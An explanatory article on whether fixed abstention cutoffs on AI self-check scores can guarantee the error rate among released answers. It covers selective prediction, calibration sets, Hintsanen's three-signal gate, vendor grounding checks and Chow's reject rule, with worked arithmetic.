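# Can a fixed abstention threshold on an AI self-check guarantee an error rate?

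## What does a self-check with a cutoff do, and what would an error guarantee promise?

In selective prediction, an AI system answers only some of the questions it receives. It drafts an answer to every question, scores the draft, and releases it only if the score reaches a set level. The idea long predates language models. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, cite a 1957 paper by Chow for it. It has a new use with language models because they produce fluent wrong answers, and a second check can sometimes detect signs of these mistakes.

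Someone has to test the level on answers already known to be right or wrong before a developer can use it to infer a limit on the percentage of released answers that are wrong. Setting the level at 0.9, for example, doesn't by itself mean that at most 10% of them are wrong.

### From query to release

A *self-check* is any procedure in which an AI system scores its own answer before releasing it. A higher *verification score* means the answer is more trusted. An answer whose score passes the cutoff is an *accepted answer*. The system *abstains* on all other answers and may then pass the case to a person or another model, which is called *deferral*.

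*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) describes a typical design. The model breaks a question into the pieces of information an answer would depend on, gives each piece a confidence between 0 and 1, and takes the mean. If the mean reaches the cutoff, the model writes its final answer from the pieces it accepted. Otherwise, it abstains. The researchers tried cutoffs of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 and chose 0.90 as a conservative setting.

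A *hand-set cutoff* is one that somebody picked by judgement, convention or default, without a statistical test on labelled answers. A *certified cutoff* is one that a statistical procedure has tied to a stated error bound using labelled answers. If one team picks 0.9 on a hunch and another settles on the same number after testing it on a thousand labelled answers, the software behaves identically for both, but only the second team has grounds for stating an error rate.

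One common source of the score is agreement among repeated answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used 50 answers to each question and took the share that gave the most common one, so 45 matching answers make a score of 0.9. The range of possible scores depends on the question's format. With four options, agreement cannot fall below a quarter even if the model picks at random, while in a mathematics contest with a thousand possible answers it can fall close to zero.

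Another source is the model's own rating. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability, called P(True), that the answer was correct. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) used a cruder method, asking models from six laboratories to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Among the answers that OpenAI's model rated at 90 or more, the average rating was about 98, but about 82% were right.

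A system can also check the answer against a source text for *entailment*, meaning that if the source is true, the answer must be true too. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a service that returns a support score from 0 to 1. Given two short texts about the film *Titanic*, an answer naming James Cameron as director and 1997 as the release year scores 0.99. An answer that names Cameron correctly but puts Brad Pitt in the cast scores 0.54. According to Google Cloud, the score "loosely approximates" the share of claims that the source supports, so a half-false answer scores near 0.5, and a cutoff of 0.5 would let the Brad Pitt answer through. The grounding check from AWS, for example, blocks any response that scores below a threshold the customer sets.

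All these numbers fit on a scale from 0 to 1, but they aren't interchangeable. One is a share of repeated samples, another is roughly a share of supported sentences, and another is a self-report. Only the self-report is meant as a probability of being right.

### Counting the errors

Take a system that receives 1,000 queries, accepts 400 of its answers, and gets 20 of those 400 wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Other names in the literature |
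|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | accepted answers ÷ all queries | 400/1,000 = 40% | coverage, retention, participation, efficiency |
| Accepted-answer error rate | wrong accepted answers ÷ accepted answers | 20/400 = 5% | selective risk |
| Joint error rate | wrong accepted answers ÷ all queries | 20/1,000 = 2% | generalized risk |

The joint error rate is the product of the other two figures, 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. Traub and colleagues explain when to quote each error rate. A patient whose scan the system has accepted and classified needs the accepted-answer error rate, because the selection has already happened. Someone comparing whole systems may prefer the joint rate, the chance that a case entering the system ends in an undetected mistake.

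Confusing the two error rates can make an unreliable system look reliable. If the same system accepted only 40 answers and got 20 of them wrong, the joint error rate would still be 2%, but half of the answers users saw would be false. A developer can make the joint rate as low as desired by having the system answer almost nothing. The accepted-answer error rate is harder to lower this way, but it is undefined when the system accepts no answers. It also leaves out withheld answers, many of which may have been right, so it needs to be reported with the acceptance rate.

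Users act on the answers they receive, so the error rate among accepted answers is the natural one to guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) likewise argues that a practical system should meet a user-specified reliability level for the answers it returns, and that better average accuracy after filtering is not enough.

### Good ranking fixes no error rate

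A score *ranks* well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. A random ranking gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. A score is *calibrated* if it equals the probability that an answer is right, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. A *bound on the accepted-answer error rate* is a guarantee that at most a target share α of the answers that pass a cutoff are wrong.

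People often treat evidence for one of these properties as evidence for another. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates stated confidence and agreement by AUROC, which does not depend on a score's scale, because stated confidence is often miscalibrated and agreement moves in coarse steps set by the number of samples. AUROC is a sensible choice for comparing scores, but it leaves out the information needed to choose a cutoff, which is a point on the scale.

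*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an extreme case where confidence never exceeds 0.001 across 10,000 answers, yet AUROC is 1. A cutoff of 0.5 would release none of those answers. A score can also be calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) considers a model that assigns the same confidence to a right prediction and a wrong one. No cutoff can separate the two, but calibration is perfect if that confidence is 0.5.

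The difficulty of the questions matters as much as the scale. Suppose 90% of a system's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones score at least 0.8. If it gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, a cutoff of 0.8 accepts 720 right answers and 20 wrong ones, an error rate of 2.7%. If it gets only 200 of 1,000 harder questions right, the same cutoff accepts 180 right answers and 80 wrong ones, an error rate of 31%. AUROC can be the same in both cases because it compares one right answer with one wrong answer, regardless of how many there are of each. Even with perfect ranking, a badly placed cutoff may not remove any errors. If every answer scores above 0.8, a cutoff of 0.8 accepts them all, and the error rate among accepted answers is the model's ordinary error rate. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) say more generally in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control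 in Large Language Models* that neither a reliable ranking nor a heuristic threshold gives statistical control over errors among accepted answers.

Measured error rates above high cutoffs vary widely. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audits models that return a decision with a confidence, and reports AUROC values from 0.80 to 0.96. When one of these models, Jev, gave a confidence of at least 0.97, 6 of 819 answers were wrong in Portuguese and 5 of 862 in English, both under 1%. Ding tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Agreement was at least 0.8 on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong.

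Models newer than GPT-4.1 still have this problem. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models including two GPT-6 models on spotting false statements. Confidence carried some information about correctness for every model and every type of hallucination. Yet on one type, gpt-6-luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95.

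### SelfCheck, an early example

*SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) presents a check for step-by-step mathematics solutions, and its results show what raising a cutoff can do. Simply asking a model whether a whole solution was correct hardly worked, because the model nearly always said yes. SelfCheck instead has the model work out what a step is for, collect the facts it depends on, redo the step without seeing the original, and compare the two versions. The model then labels the comparison "supports", "contradicts" or "is not directly related to".

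The verification score is then w = 2 × sigmoid(−C − 0.3U), where C counts the contradicted steps, U counts the unrelated ones, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A solution with no contradicted or unrelated steps scores 1. A single contradicted step lowers the score to 0.54, and a single unrelated step lowers it to 0.85. These values depend on the weights 1 and 0.3, which the researchers chose themselves, so there is no reason to read 0.54 as a 54% chance of being right.

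The score was useful for ranking solutions. When Miao and colleagues raised the cutoff, the share of correct solutions among those that passed rose from 67.5% to 76.5% on GSM8K (primary-school problems), from 59.4% to 82.2% on MathQA (middle-school level) and from 34.6% to 50.8% on MATH (competition problems). The higher cutoff also rejected more correct solutions, which they considered acceptable where accepting a wrong solution does more harm than rejecting a correct one. They gave no bound on the error rate at any cutoff. At the higher cutoff, about 24% of the accepted solutions were still wrong on GSM8K and about 49% on MATH, and no one could have predicted from these figures the error rate on a fourth collection of problems.

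### What "at most 5% wrong" can mean

If the 1,000 queries were a test with known answers, the 5% would be an *observed error rate* for 400 particular answers. The rate over future queries could be higher. A standard binomial calculation puts it below about 7.2% with 95% confidence, provided that future queries come from the same source and nobody used those 400 answers to choose the cutoff.

Statements about future answers need a *calibration set*, which is a set of labelled examples, kept apart from training, that a procedure uses to set or test the cutoff. Despite its name, a calibration set need not produce a calibrated score. The examples also have to resemble the future cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls a sequence *exchangeable* if, informally, it is equally likely to appear in any order. If the calibration questions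 and the next real query are exchangeable and are pooled together, each item in the pool is equally likely to be the new one. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though those draws are not independent. Calibration questions from January and queries from December are not exchangeable if users have begun to ask about other things in the meantime, which is a case of *distribution shift*. *Conformal methods*, which set a cutoff from the ranks or losses of calibration examples, rely on exchangeability instead of a model of the data.

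The cutoff also depends on the random draw of the calibration set, so a different draw would have produced a different cutoff. Suppose ten teams follow the same procedure, each with its own calibration set, and end up with the same acceptance rate. Five get cutoffs with a true error rate of 2%, and five get cutoffs with 8%. "At most 5% wrong" holds *on average over calibration sets*, but half the teams are running systems that exceed 5%.

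The alternative is a bound that holds with confidence 1−δ for the cutoff actually deployed, where 1−δ is the probability, over draws of the calibration set, that the procedure yields a cutoff that meets the target. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, no more than one team in ten should have an error rate above 5% in the long run. This is usually what a buyer has in mind, but it does not guarantee that the average error rate across teams is at most 5%. If nine teams end up at 4% and the tenth at 24%, the target holds with 90% confidence, but the average is 6%.

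Papers do not always make clear which kind of bound they offer. Wang and colleagues control the error rate averaged over both calibration data and future cases, and they state that this implies no guarantee for each individual threshold. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) proves an average result that becomes exact only as the calibration set grows without limit. It warns against presenting this result as a guarantee for a finite sample or for the particular calibration set used.

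How much the difference matters depends largely on sample size. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates study a related guarantee, which limits how often a set of candidate answers misses the true one. With a 10% target, their formula gives the miss rate a standard deviation across calibration sets of about three percentage points for 100 examples and about one point for 1,000. Their result for a particular calibration set assumes independent draws, a stronger condition than exchangeability, because without independence the calibration scores can't be relied on to settle near their true distribution.

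A confidence statement also applies only to the system that produced the scores. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which checks mathematical answers with the proof checker Lean, bounds the error rate among accepted answers with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration sample. Its certificate covers the complete frozen pipeline, including candidate generation, translation into formal language, proof search and selection. If a team swaps in a newer model, the certificate no longer applies.

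Both kinds of bound apply to the accepted answers as a whole. Suppose that of 400 accepted answers, 300 concern general knowledge, with 5 wrong, and 100 concern tax law, with 15 wrong. The overall error rate is 5%, but a user who asks only about tax law faces an error rate of 15%.

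## How often are accepted answers wrong under a hand-set cutoff?

A hand-set cutoff has neither kind of bound, so the only way to find out how many of its accepted answers are wrong is to count them on questions like the ones users will ask. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) describes one such cutoff in enough detail for a reader to count the wrong answers, and the count is a good deal higher than a reader would expect from the headline figures.

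### A gate built from three signals

Hintsanen's gate uses only the text that a model produces, so it works on models whose internals the developer can't access. It computes three numbers between 0 and 1. Agreement, A, is the share of answers that match the majority when the model answers the question three times with some randomness in its choice of words. Paraphrase stability, P, is the word overlap between the model's answers to the original question and to a reworded version. Citation coverage, C, is the share of content words in the answer that also occur in the source text supplied with the question, or 0 if there is no source.

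The gate combines them into a *support deficit*, where a higher number means less trust:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

The gate abstains if the deficit S exceeds 0.55, so it releases an answer if the three signals A, P and C add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 3. For example, it releases an answer with A = 1, P = 0.6 and C = 0.5, which has a deficit of 0.30. It withholds one with A = 1/3, P = 0.4 and C = 0.3, which has a deficit of 0.66.

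The formula takes a plain average, so a high value on one signal makes up for a low value on another. If the model gives the same answer three times out of three, P and C together need to contribute only 0.35. Hintsanen states the 0.55 cutoff without deriving it from labelled answers, so it is hand-set.

### Fifty questions, counted again

The main test has 50 items in five groups of ten. Items in the first group can be answered from the supplied source. In the second, the source is empty or lacks the answer. The third has two sources that contradict each other, the fourth has a source on the right topic that leaves out the answer, and the fifth pairs unanswerable questions with a demand for a confident reply. The system should answer the items in the first group and refuse the other 40.

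Hintsanen tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo) under four conditions: a plain prompt, a prompt telling the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, the gate applied to the plain prompt, and a combined system that withholds an answer if the model refuses or the gate blocks it. The paper gives accuracy, hallucination and abstention as percentages of all 50 items. It does not report the error rate among accepted answers, but we can calculate it from these percentages by dividing the number of wrong released answers by the total number released.

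| Model | Condition | Answers released | Wrong | Hallucination rate as reported | Accepted-answer error rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | plain prompt | 29 | 19 | 38% | 66% |
| | instruction | 9 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | gate | 20 | 10 | 20% | 50% |
| | combined | 9 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | plain prompt | 25 | 15 | 30% | 60% |
| | instruction | 9 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | gate | 19 | 9 | 18% | 47% |
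| | combined | 9 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | plain prompt | 35 | 25 | 50% | 71% |
| | instruction | 12 | 3 | 6% | 25% |
| | gate | 22 | 12 | 24% | 55% |
| | combined | 11 | 2 | 4% | 18% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the gate cut the number of wrong answers from 19 to 10 and blocked none of the answerable questions. But it released only 10 right answers, so half of the answers a user would have seen were wrong. The reported 20% is a joint error rate, which divides the 10 wrong answers by all 50 questions, including the 30 that the system declined to answer.

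"Wrong" here nearly always means that the system answered when it should have abstained. Hintsanen counts an answer as a hallucination if the model picked one of two contradictory sources, even if it happened to pick the true one. This standard is reasonable for a system that is supposed to answer only from good evidence, but it's stricter than counting false statements.

Accuracy can mislead in the same way as the hallucination rate, because Hintsanen counts a correct refusal as a success. The correct response to 40 of the 50 items was to refuse, so a program that refused everything would have scored 80% accuracy and 0% hallucination. The gate also scored 80% accuracy with GPT-4o-mini.

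The combined system looks much better, with 98% accuracy and no hallucinations on the two larger models, but each of those models had only nine accepted answers. Nine correct answers in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 28% at 95% confidence, because a system that is wrong 28% of the time would still get all nine right about once in twenty tries. The gate also seems to have added little to the instruction. On GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, the instruction alone gave exactly the same totals as the combined system. On GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate removed one wrong answer.

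### Consistent, stable and wrong

Seven of the gate's ten errors with GPT-4o-mini came from the ten items with conflicting sources. The model answered all of these items under the plain prompt, and the gate stopped three. GPT-4o's failure rate on these items was also 70%.

Suppose one document gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and another gives 1936. The model answers 1932 each time, so A is high. It gives the same answer when the question is reworded, so P is high too. The answer's words appear in one of the documents, which raises C. No part of the calculation compares the documents with each other.

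For these failures, Hintsanen found A of at least 0.67, P of at least 0.46 and C of at least 0.26. Even an answer with the lowest value on all three would have a deficit of about 0.54, just inside the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to 0.50 might have stopped some of them, but Hintsanen argues that such answers look the same as well-grounded ones on agreement and stability. If so, no cutoff on those signals can separate the two. Hintsanen suggests adding a separate check for contradictions in the sources. The instruction to abstain already worked as a check of this kind, since GPT-4o-mini refused all ten conflicting items when given it.

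Models can also repeat a mistake when no sources conflict. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning across 15 further samples. They counted such errors on science and trivia questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

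Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, a score that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent wrong answers and between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The second result follows partly from the definition, since the score measures disagreement and there is none when all the samples agree. It still matters for cutoffs, because if the errors that better models eliminate are mostly inconsistent ones, a growing share of the remaining errors will pass any cutoff on agreement.

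A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues combined a detector trained on the answering model's internal states with one trained on a second model's. This raised AUROC on self-consistent errors, for example from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama3.1-8B on the science questions.

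### The same cutoff on a different mix of questions

The 50% error rate depends on both the gate and Hintsanen's mix of questions. The gate should have refused four-fifths of the questions, a much larger share than most products would receive. The results allow a rough estimate of the error rate for other mixes.

With GPT-4o-mini, the gate released all ten answers to answerable items and 10 of the 40 answers it should have withheld, or 25%. Let u be the share of incoming questions that the system ought to refuse. Out of all queries, it then releases a share 1 − u of right answers and a share 0.25u of wrong ones, so

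accepted-answer error rate = 0.25u / (1 − u + 0.25u) = 0.25u / (1 − 0.75u)

How often accepted answers are wrong depends on the kind of questions that should be refused, as well as how many there are. The gate released 70% of answers when sources conflicted, but none when the source was empty or lacked the information. If every question that should be refused had conflicting sources, 0.7 would replace 0.25 in the first form of the equation.

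| Share of questions to refuse (u) | Error rate with Hintsanen's mix of such questions | Error rate if all of them have conflicting sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 74% |

The cutoff is 0.55 throughout. With Hintsanen's mix, a team that wanted at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong would meet its target as long as no more than about 17% of the questions should be refused. Above that share, it would miss the target without any change in the software, and the team couldn't tell from the scores.

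These figures are only illustrations, because the 25% comes from just 40 items. Even if those items were random draws from a real stream of questions, the plausible range for that percentage would be about 13% to 41%. At u = 0.5, the error rate would then be between 11% and 29%. The calculation also assumes that the gate would keep releasing every answer to an answerable question, and ten successes out of ten are weak evidence for that.

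*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests realistic values for u, because it measured a similar quantity. It reports how often the text supplied with a question contains enough information for a definite answer, counting contradictory or inconclusive text as insufficient. A Gemini model labelled the items, after agreeing with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. On Musique, a benchmark of questions that require combining two to four facts, 55.4% of the items had insufficient text. The share was much lower on FreshQA, where people had picked web pages to support the answers. At u = 0.554, Hintsanen's gate would have an error rate of about 24%.

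### A test with no sources at all

Hintsanen also ran a larger test on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and left the source field empty for every question. The gate abstained on 98 of the 100 questions with GPT-4o-mini, 99 with GPT-4o and all 100 with GPT-3.5-turbo. Under the plain prompt, the models answered every question, and Hintsanen counted this as 100% hallucination.

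These results are weak evidence about whether the gate detects falsehoods, because removing one of the three signals makes the fixed cutoff much harder to pass whether or not the answer is true. With no source, C is always 0, so the gate abstains whenever A + P is below 1.35. If the three samples all differ, A is 1/3 and the answer can't pass at any value of P. If two match, P has to reach 0.68, and if all three match, it only has to reach 0.35. P measures overlap in wording, so two answers that agree in substance can still get a low value if they are worded differently.

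The scoring doesn't separate the two either, because Hintsanen counts every item as one to refuse, so a true answer from the model's own knowledge counts as a hallucination. Such answers are common. Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the supplied text was insufficient. A one-line rule that refuses whenever the source field is empty would have scored 100% on Hintsanen's test.

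The test measures how well the system enforces abstention. GPT-3.5-turbo followed the written instruction to abstain on only 62 of the 100 questions, and the gate enforced it on the other 38. Such a gate is useful in a product that must never answer without a source, whether or not the answer is true.

Hintsanen calls the work a proof of concept and asks for larger samples and established benchmarks. Hintsanen acknowledges that the items were written to isolate particular conditions and do not approximate real queries, that all three models come from one company, and that P and C measure word overlap. Other listed limitations are the equal weighting of the signals, the single wording of the instruction, and the restriction to factual questions. If a developer removes the randomness from the model's output, all three samples may become identical, which would make A equal 1 for every question.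 The two newer models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the dependence on u is arithmetic and applies to any model.

### A larger test, and a cutoff tuned for something else

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) offers a steadier estimate for a similar kind of check. It describes a six-layer system for companies and tests two of the layers. One is a language model that judges the answer, and the other is a matching check that compares values in the answer with the source by exact match, near match and arithmetic. The judge ranked answers better, with an AUROC of about 0.84 against 0.64, but the researchers set a cutoff only for the matching check. They used answers by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral and Llama 2 in which human annotators had marked unsupported passages. They chose the cutoff on 15,090 of these answers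 and applied it unchanged to another 2,700.

They had plenty of labels, but they used them to maximise F1, an average of recall (the share of bad answers that the check flags) and precision (the share of flagged answers that are bad). On the 2,700 test answers, recall was 0.842 and precision 0.415. About 35% of the answers, or roughly 942, contained a hallucination. At that recall, the check caught about 793 of them, and at that precision, it must have flagged about 1,911 answers in all. That leaves about 789 accepted answers, of which about 149, or 19%, contain a hallucination.

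The check reduces the error rate from 35% to 19% but withholds 71% of the answers. The cutoff was chosen for its F1 score, which balances catching errors against avoiding false alarms, and not to meet an error limit, so the remaining errors don't mean it failed. Using labelled data to set a cutoff limits the error rate among accepted answers only if the procedure is designed to meet such a limit.

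The paper's title refers to the behaviour of the whole system, and the text states that some errors will still escape, "bounded by the product of the layers' individual misses". That product is correct if the layers fail independently, in which case three layers that each miss 30% of errors would let through 2.7%. If all three miss the same errors, 30% get through. With Hintsanen's conflicting sources, three signals fail on the same items for the same reason.

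### What vendors recommend

Companies that sell grounding checks mostly let the customer set the cutoff. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for building applications on language models, scores each response for grounding in the source and relevance to the question. It blocks the response if either score falls below a threshold, which the customer can set from 0 to 0.99. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* calls 0.7 a "reasonable starting point" for conversational and reasoning uses on the Standard tier.

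AWS warns that the same response can receive different grounding scores on the Classic and Standard tiers, and it tells customers who switch to retest their thresholds on their own data. On Classic, any information that the source doesn't state lowers the score, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. Standard is more tolerant of both. A developer can switch tiers by accident, because a Standard guardrail goes back to Classic if it is updated through the API without the tier setting. The cutoff stays at 0.7 but then applies to Classic scores.

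The threshold may not stop an irrelevant response from reaching the user when an application streams text as the model writes it, because the full response can appear before Bedrock marks it as irrelevant.

In its launch announcement, *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024), AWS claimed that the product filters "over 75%" of hallucinated responses in summarisation and in question answering from retrieved documents. A filter that catches 75% of hallucinated responses releases the other 25%, the same share that Hintsanen's gate released, so the same table gives a rough idea of the error rate among released responses. If a fifth of all responses are hallucinated and the filter blocks no good ones, about 6% of the released responses are still bad. If it also blocks some good ones, the share is higher. The announcement's worked example uses a grounding threshold of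 0.85 and a relevance threshold of 0.5, but AWS does not tie the 75% to those or any other settings.

Google's grounding check has a default citation threshold of 0.6, which sets how strongly a claim must match a source passage before the service cites the passage. It is not a minimum score for releasing an answer. A higher threshold gives fewer but stronger citations. Google Cloud suggests that chatbots can use the check to filter out responses likely to contain hallucinated claims, but the developer still has to decide how many missing citations to allow.

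The service's support score is roughly the share of an answer's claims that are supported. Google Cloud treats each sentence as one claim, so a single false sentence lowers the score less in a longer answer. If the score were exactly the supported share, a cutoff of 0.8 would block a two-sentence answer with one false sentence but release a ten-sentence answer with one false sentence. If an answer counts as wrong when any part of it is false, the error rate would rise with the length of the answers.

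AWS and Google present these numbers as settings to adjust, and neither claims that its number is a probability or a limit on errors. A citation threshold of 0.6 applies to citations, not to whole answers.

The effect of a threshold depends on how the score is defined, as two other products show. In OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, the recommended starting value is also 0.7, but the score expresses confidence that a text *is* a hallucination, so raising the threshold lets more text through, whereas on Bedrock it lets less through. In NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, a sample configuration refuses to respond if the accuracy score is below 0.5. The underlying check asks a model for a yes or no and turns the reply into a number only to match the format of other methods. If yes becomes 1 and no becomes 0, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 would give the same results as 0.5.

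The two products also handle a failed check in opposite ways. If the checking model returns malformed output, OpenAI's tool reports a confidence of 0 and doesn't flag the text, so the answer goes out unchecked. If the checking model reaches its output limit before giving a verdict, NVIDIA's tool returns 0 and blocks the answer. Changing the cutoff doesn't catch the answers that OpenAI's tool lets through this way.

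OpenAI publishes test results on 300 statements about company filings, half of them contradicted or unsupported. With the default checking model, gpt-4.1-mini, a setting that catches 80% of the bad statements has a precision of 0.806, meaning that about 81% of the statements it flags are bad. These figures imply that about 20% of the statements it lets through would also be bad. If only one statement in ten were bad, fewer than 3% of the statements let through at the same setting would be bad, but about two-thirds of the flagged statements would be false alarms. OpenAI reports precision at chosen catch rates but does not say which catch rate a threshold of 0.7 would produce.

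### The case for using one anyway

Developers can set a cutoff by hand on a new product's first day, before they have any labelled answers. They can explain it easily to a manager and adjust it when users complain. AWS, for example, suggests a high threshold for a customer-facing finance application. This is sensible advice, even though nobody can say what error rate will result.

Comparing a score with a cutoff takes almost no time or computation, but producing the score may take much more. Google Cloud designed its check to take less than half a second so that a chatbot can run it on every reply. OpenAI's check takes a median of about 7 seconds with gpt-4.1-mini and 34 seconds with gpt-5. Hintsanen's combined system needs about 22 model calls per question, which Hintsanen considers justified in medicine, law or finance but not in casual conversation. Hand-set and certified cutoffs both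 need a score, so the time and computation required to produce it don't favor either one.

For a given set of answers and scores, making a hand-set cutoff stricter can only remove answers, so the number of wrong answers released can't go up. This holds without any labels, and in this sense AWS is right that a higher threshold makes users less likely to see hallucinated content. But the error rate among accepted answers can still rise. Suppose a system releases 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a stricter cutoff removes 30 right answers and 1 wrong one. Users now see 9 wrong answers out of 69, and the error rate has gone from 10% to 13%. This happens when right answers are concentrated just above the old cutoff and the errors score higher, as self-consistent errors do on a measure of agreement.

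A rough, hand-set cutoff may well be the best option available for a low-stakes product, or for the first weeks of a more serious one. The developers can estimate its error rate on current traffic by having people label a random sample of the answers it releases. If human reviewers already label the cases on which the system abstains, those labels can't be used to estimate the error rate among released answers.

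## Is a fixed cutoff enough if the score is a true probability?

A score of 0.9 from Hintsanen's gate or Google's grounding check does not mean a 90% chance that the answer is right. If it did, the cutoff itself would limit the error rate, with no need for a test on labelled answers. This is the best argument for a fixed cutoff, and it is decades older than language models.

### Chow's rule

Chow set out the rule in 1957 and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs c, somewhere between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, releasing it costs 1 − p on average and withholding it costs c. Releasing is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ c, so the system should

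answer exactly when p ≥ 1 − c

If a mistake costs ten times as much as an abstention, then c = 0.1 and the cutoff is 0.9.

The rule minimises expected loss and also limits errors. Suppose the score is calibrated, so that it equals the probability of being right at every level. Then at most a share c of the answers at each accepted score is wrong, so the error rate among all accepted answers is at most c, and usually lower. With a cutoff of 0.9, the error rate is 10% if every accepted answer scores exactly 0.9, and 5% if the accepted scores are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.

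A developer who only wants to limit the overall error rate can therefore use a lower cutoff. Suppose 500 answers score 0.99 and 200 score 0.90. A cutoff of 0.95 releases only the first group, with about 5 errors. Releasing both groups gives about 25 errors in 700 answers, or 3.6%, which still meets a 5% target. The stricter cutoff has the added benefit of withholding the group in which one answer in ten is wrong.

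Chow's 1970 paper also shows how to calculate the joint error rate from the abstention rate at each cutoff. Suppose that lowering the cutoff from 0.91 to 0.90 means the system answers another 5% of all queries. Between 9% and 10% of those answers are wrong, so the joint error rate rises by just under half a percentage point. Adding up these increases from the top of the scale down to any cutoff gives the joint error rate at that cutoff, without the need to label any answers.

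Deciding whether to abstain doesn't require full calibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2 the system only has to know whether the probability is above 0.8, not whether it is above 0.88 or 0.96. But *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that such probabilities are hard to estimate with deep neural networks. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the estimates contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and abstentions.

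### Writing the cutoff into the prompt

A developer can try to leave the decision to answer or abstain entirely to the language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding an instruction to each test question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. Several school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties.

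The penalty makes t the break-even point. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p > t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and an answer with a 75% chance of being right scores 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 on average. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds.) This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t, so at this threshold a model with accurate beliefs that followed the instruction would be wrong on at most 25% of the answers it gave.

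The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses the correct penalty of 3 and tests four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 all four had negative scores, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

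A negative score also means that more than a fraction 1 − t of the answers given were wrong, and the size of the score gives a minimum error rate. At t = 0.9, a model that answers a fraction q of the questions and gets a fraction e of those answers wrong scores q(1 − 10e). The four scores ranged from −1.01 for Claude Opus 4.5 to −1.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. Since q is at most 1, at least 20% of Claude's answers and 25% of Gemini's were wrong, although the instruction should have kept errors to 10%.

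In a simple self-check, each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were not, the system withheld the answer. At t = 0.5, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and the other three scores by smaller amounts.

### What a small calibration error can hide

Developers usually measure calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sort answers into groups by score, find the gap between the mean score and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

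Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers. It scores 100 of them at 0.95, but only 75 of those are right. The other 900 score below 0.9 and are perfectly calibrated. The scores in the top group are 20 percentage points too high, and the group holds a tenth of the answers, so the expected calibration error is 2 points, which would look excellent. But a cutoff of 0.9 releases only those 100 answers, and 25% of them are wrong, even though the scores implied 5% and Chow's rule seemed to guarantee at most 10%.

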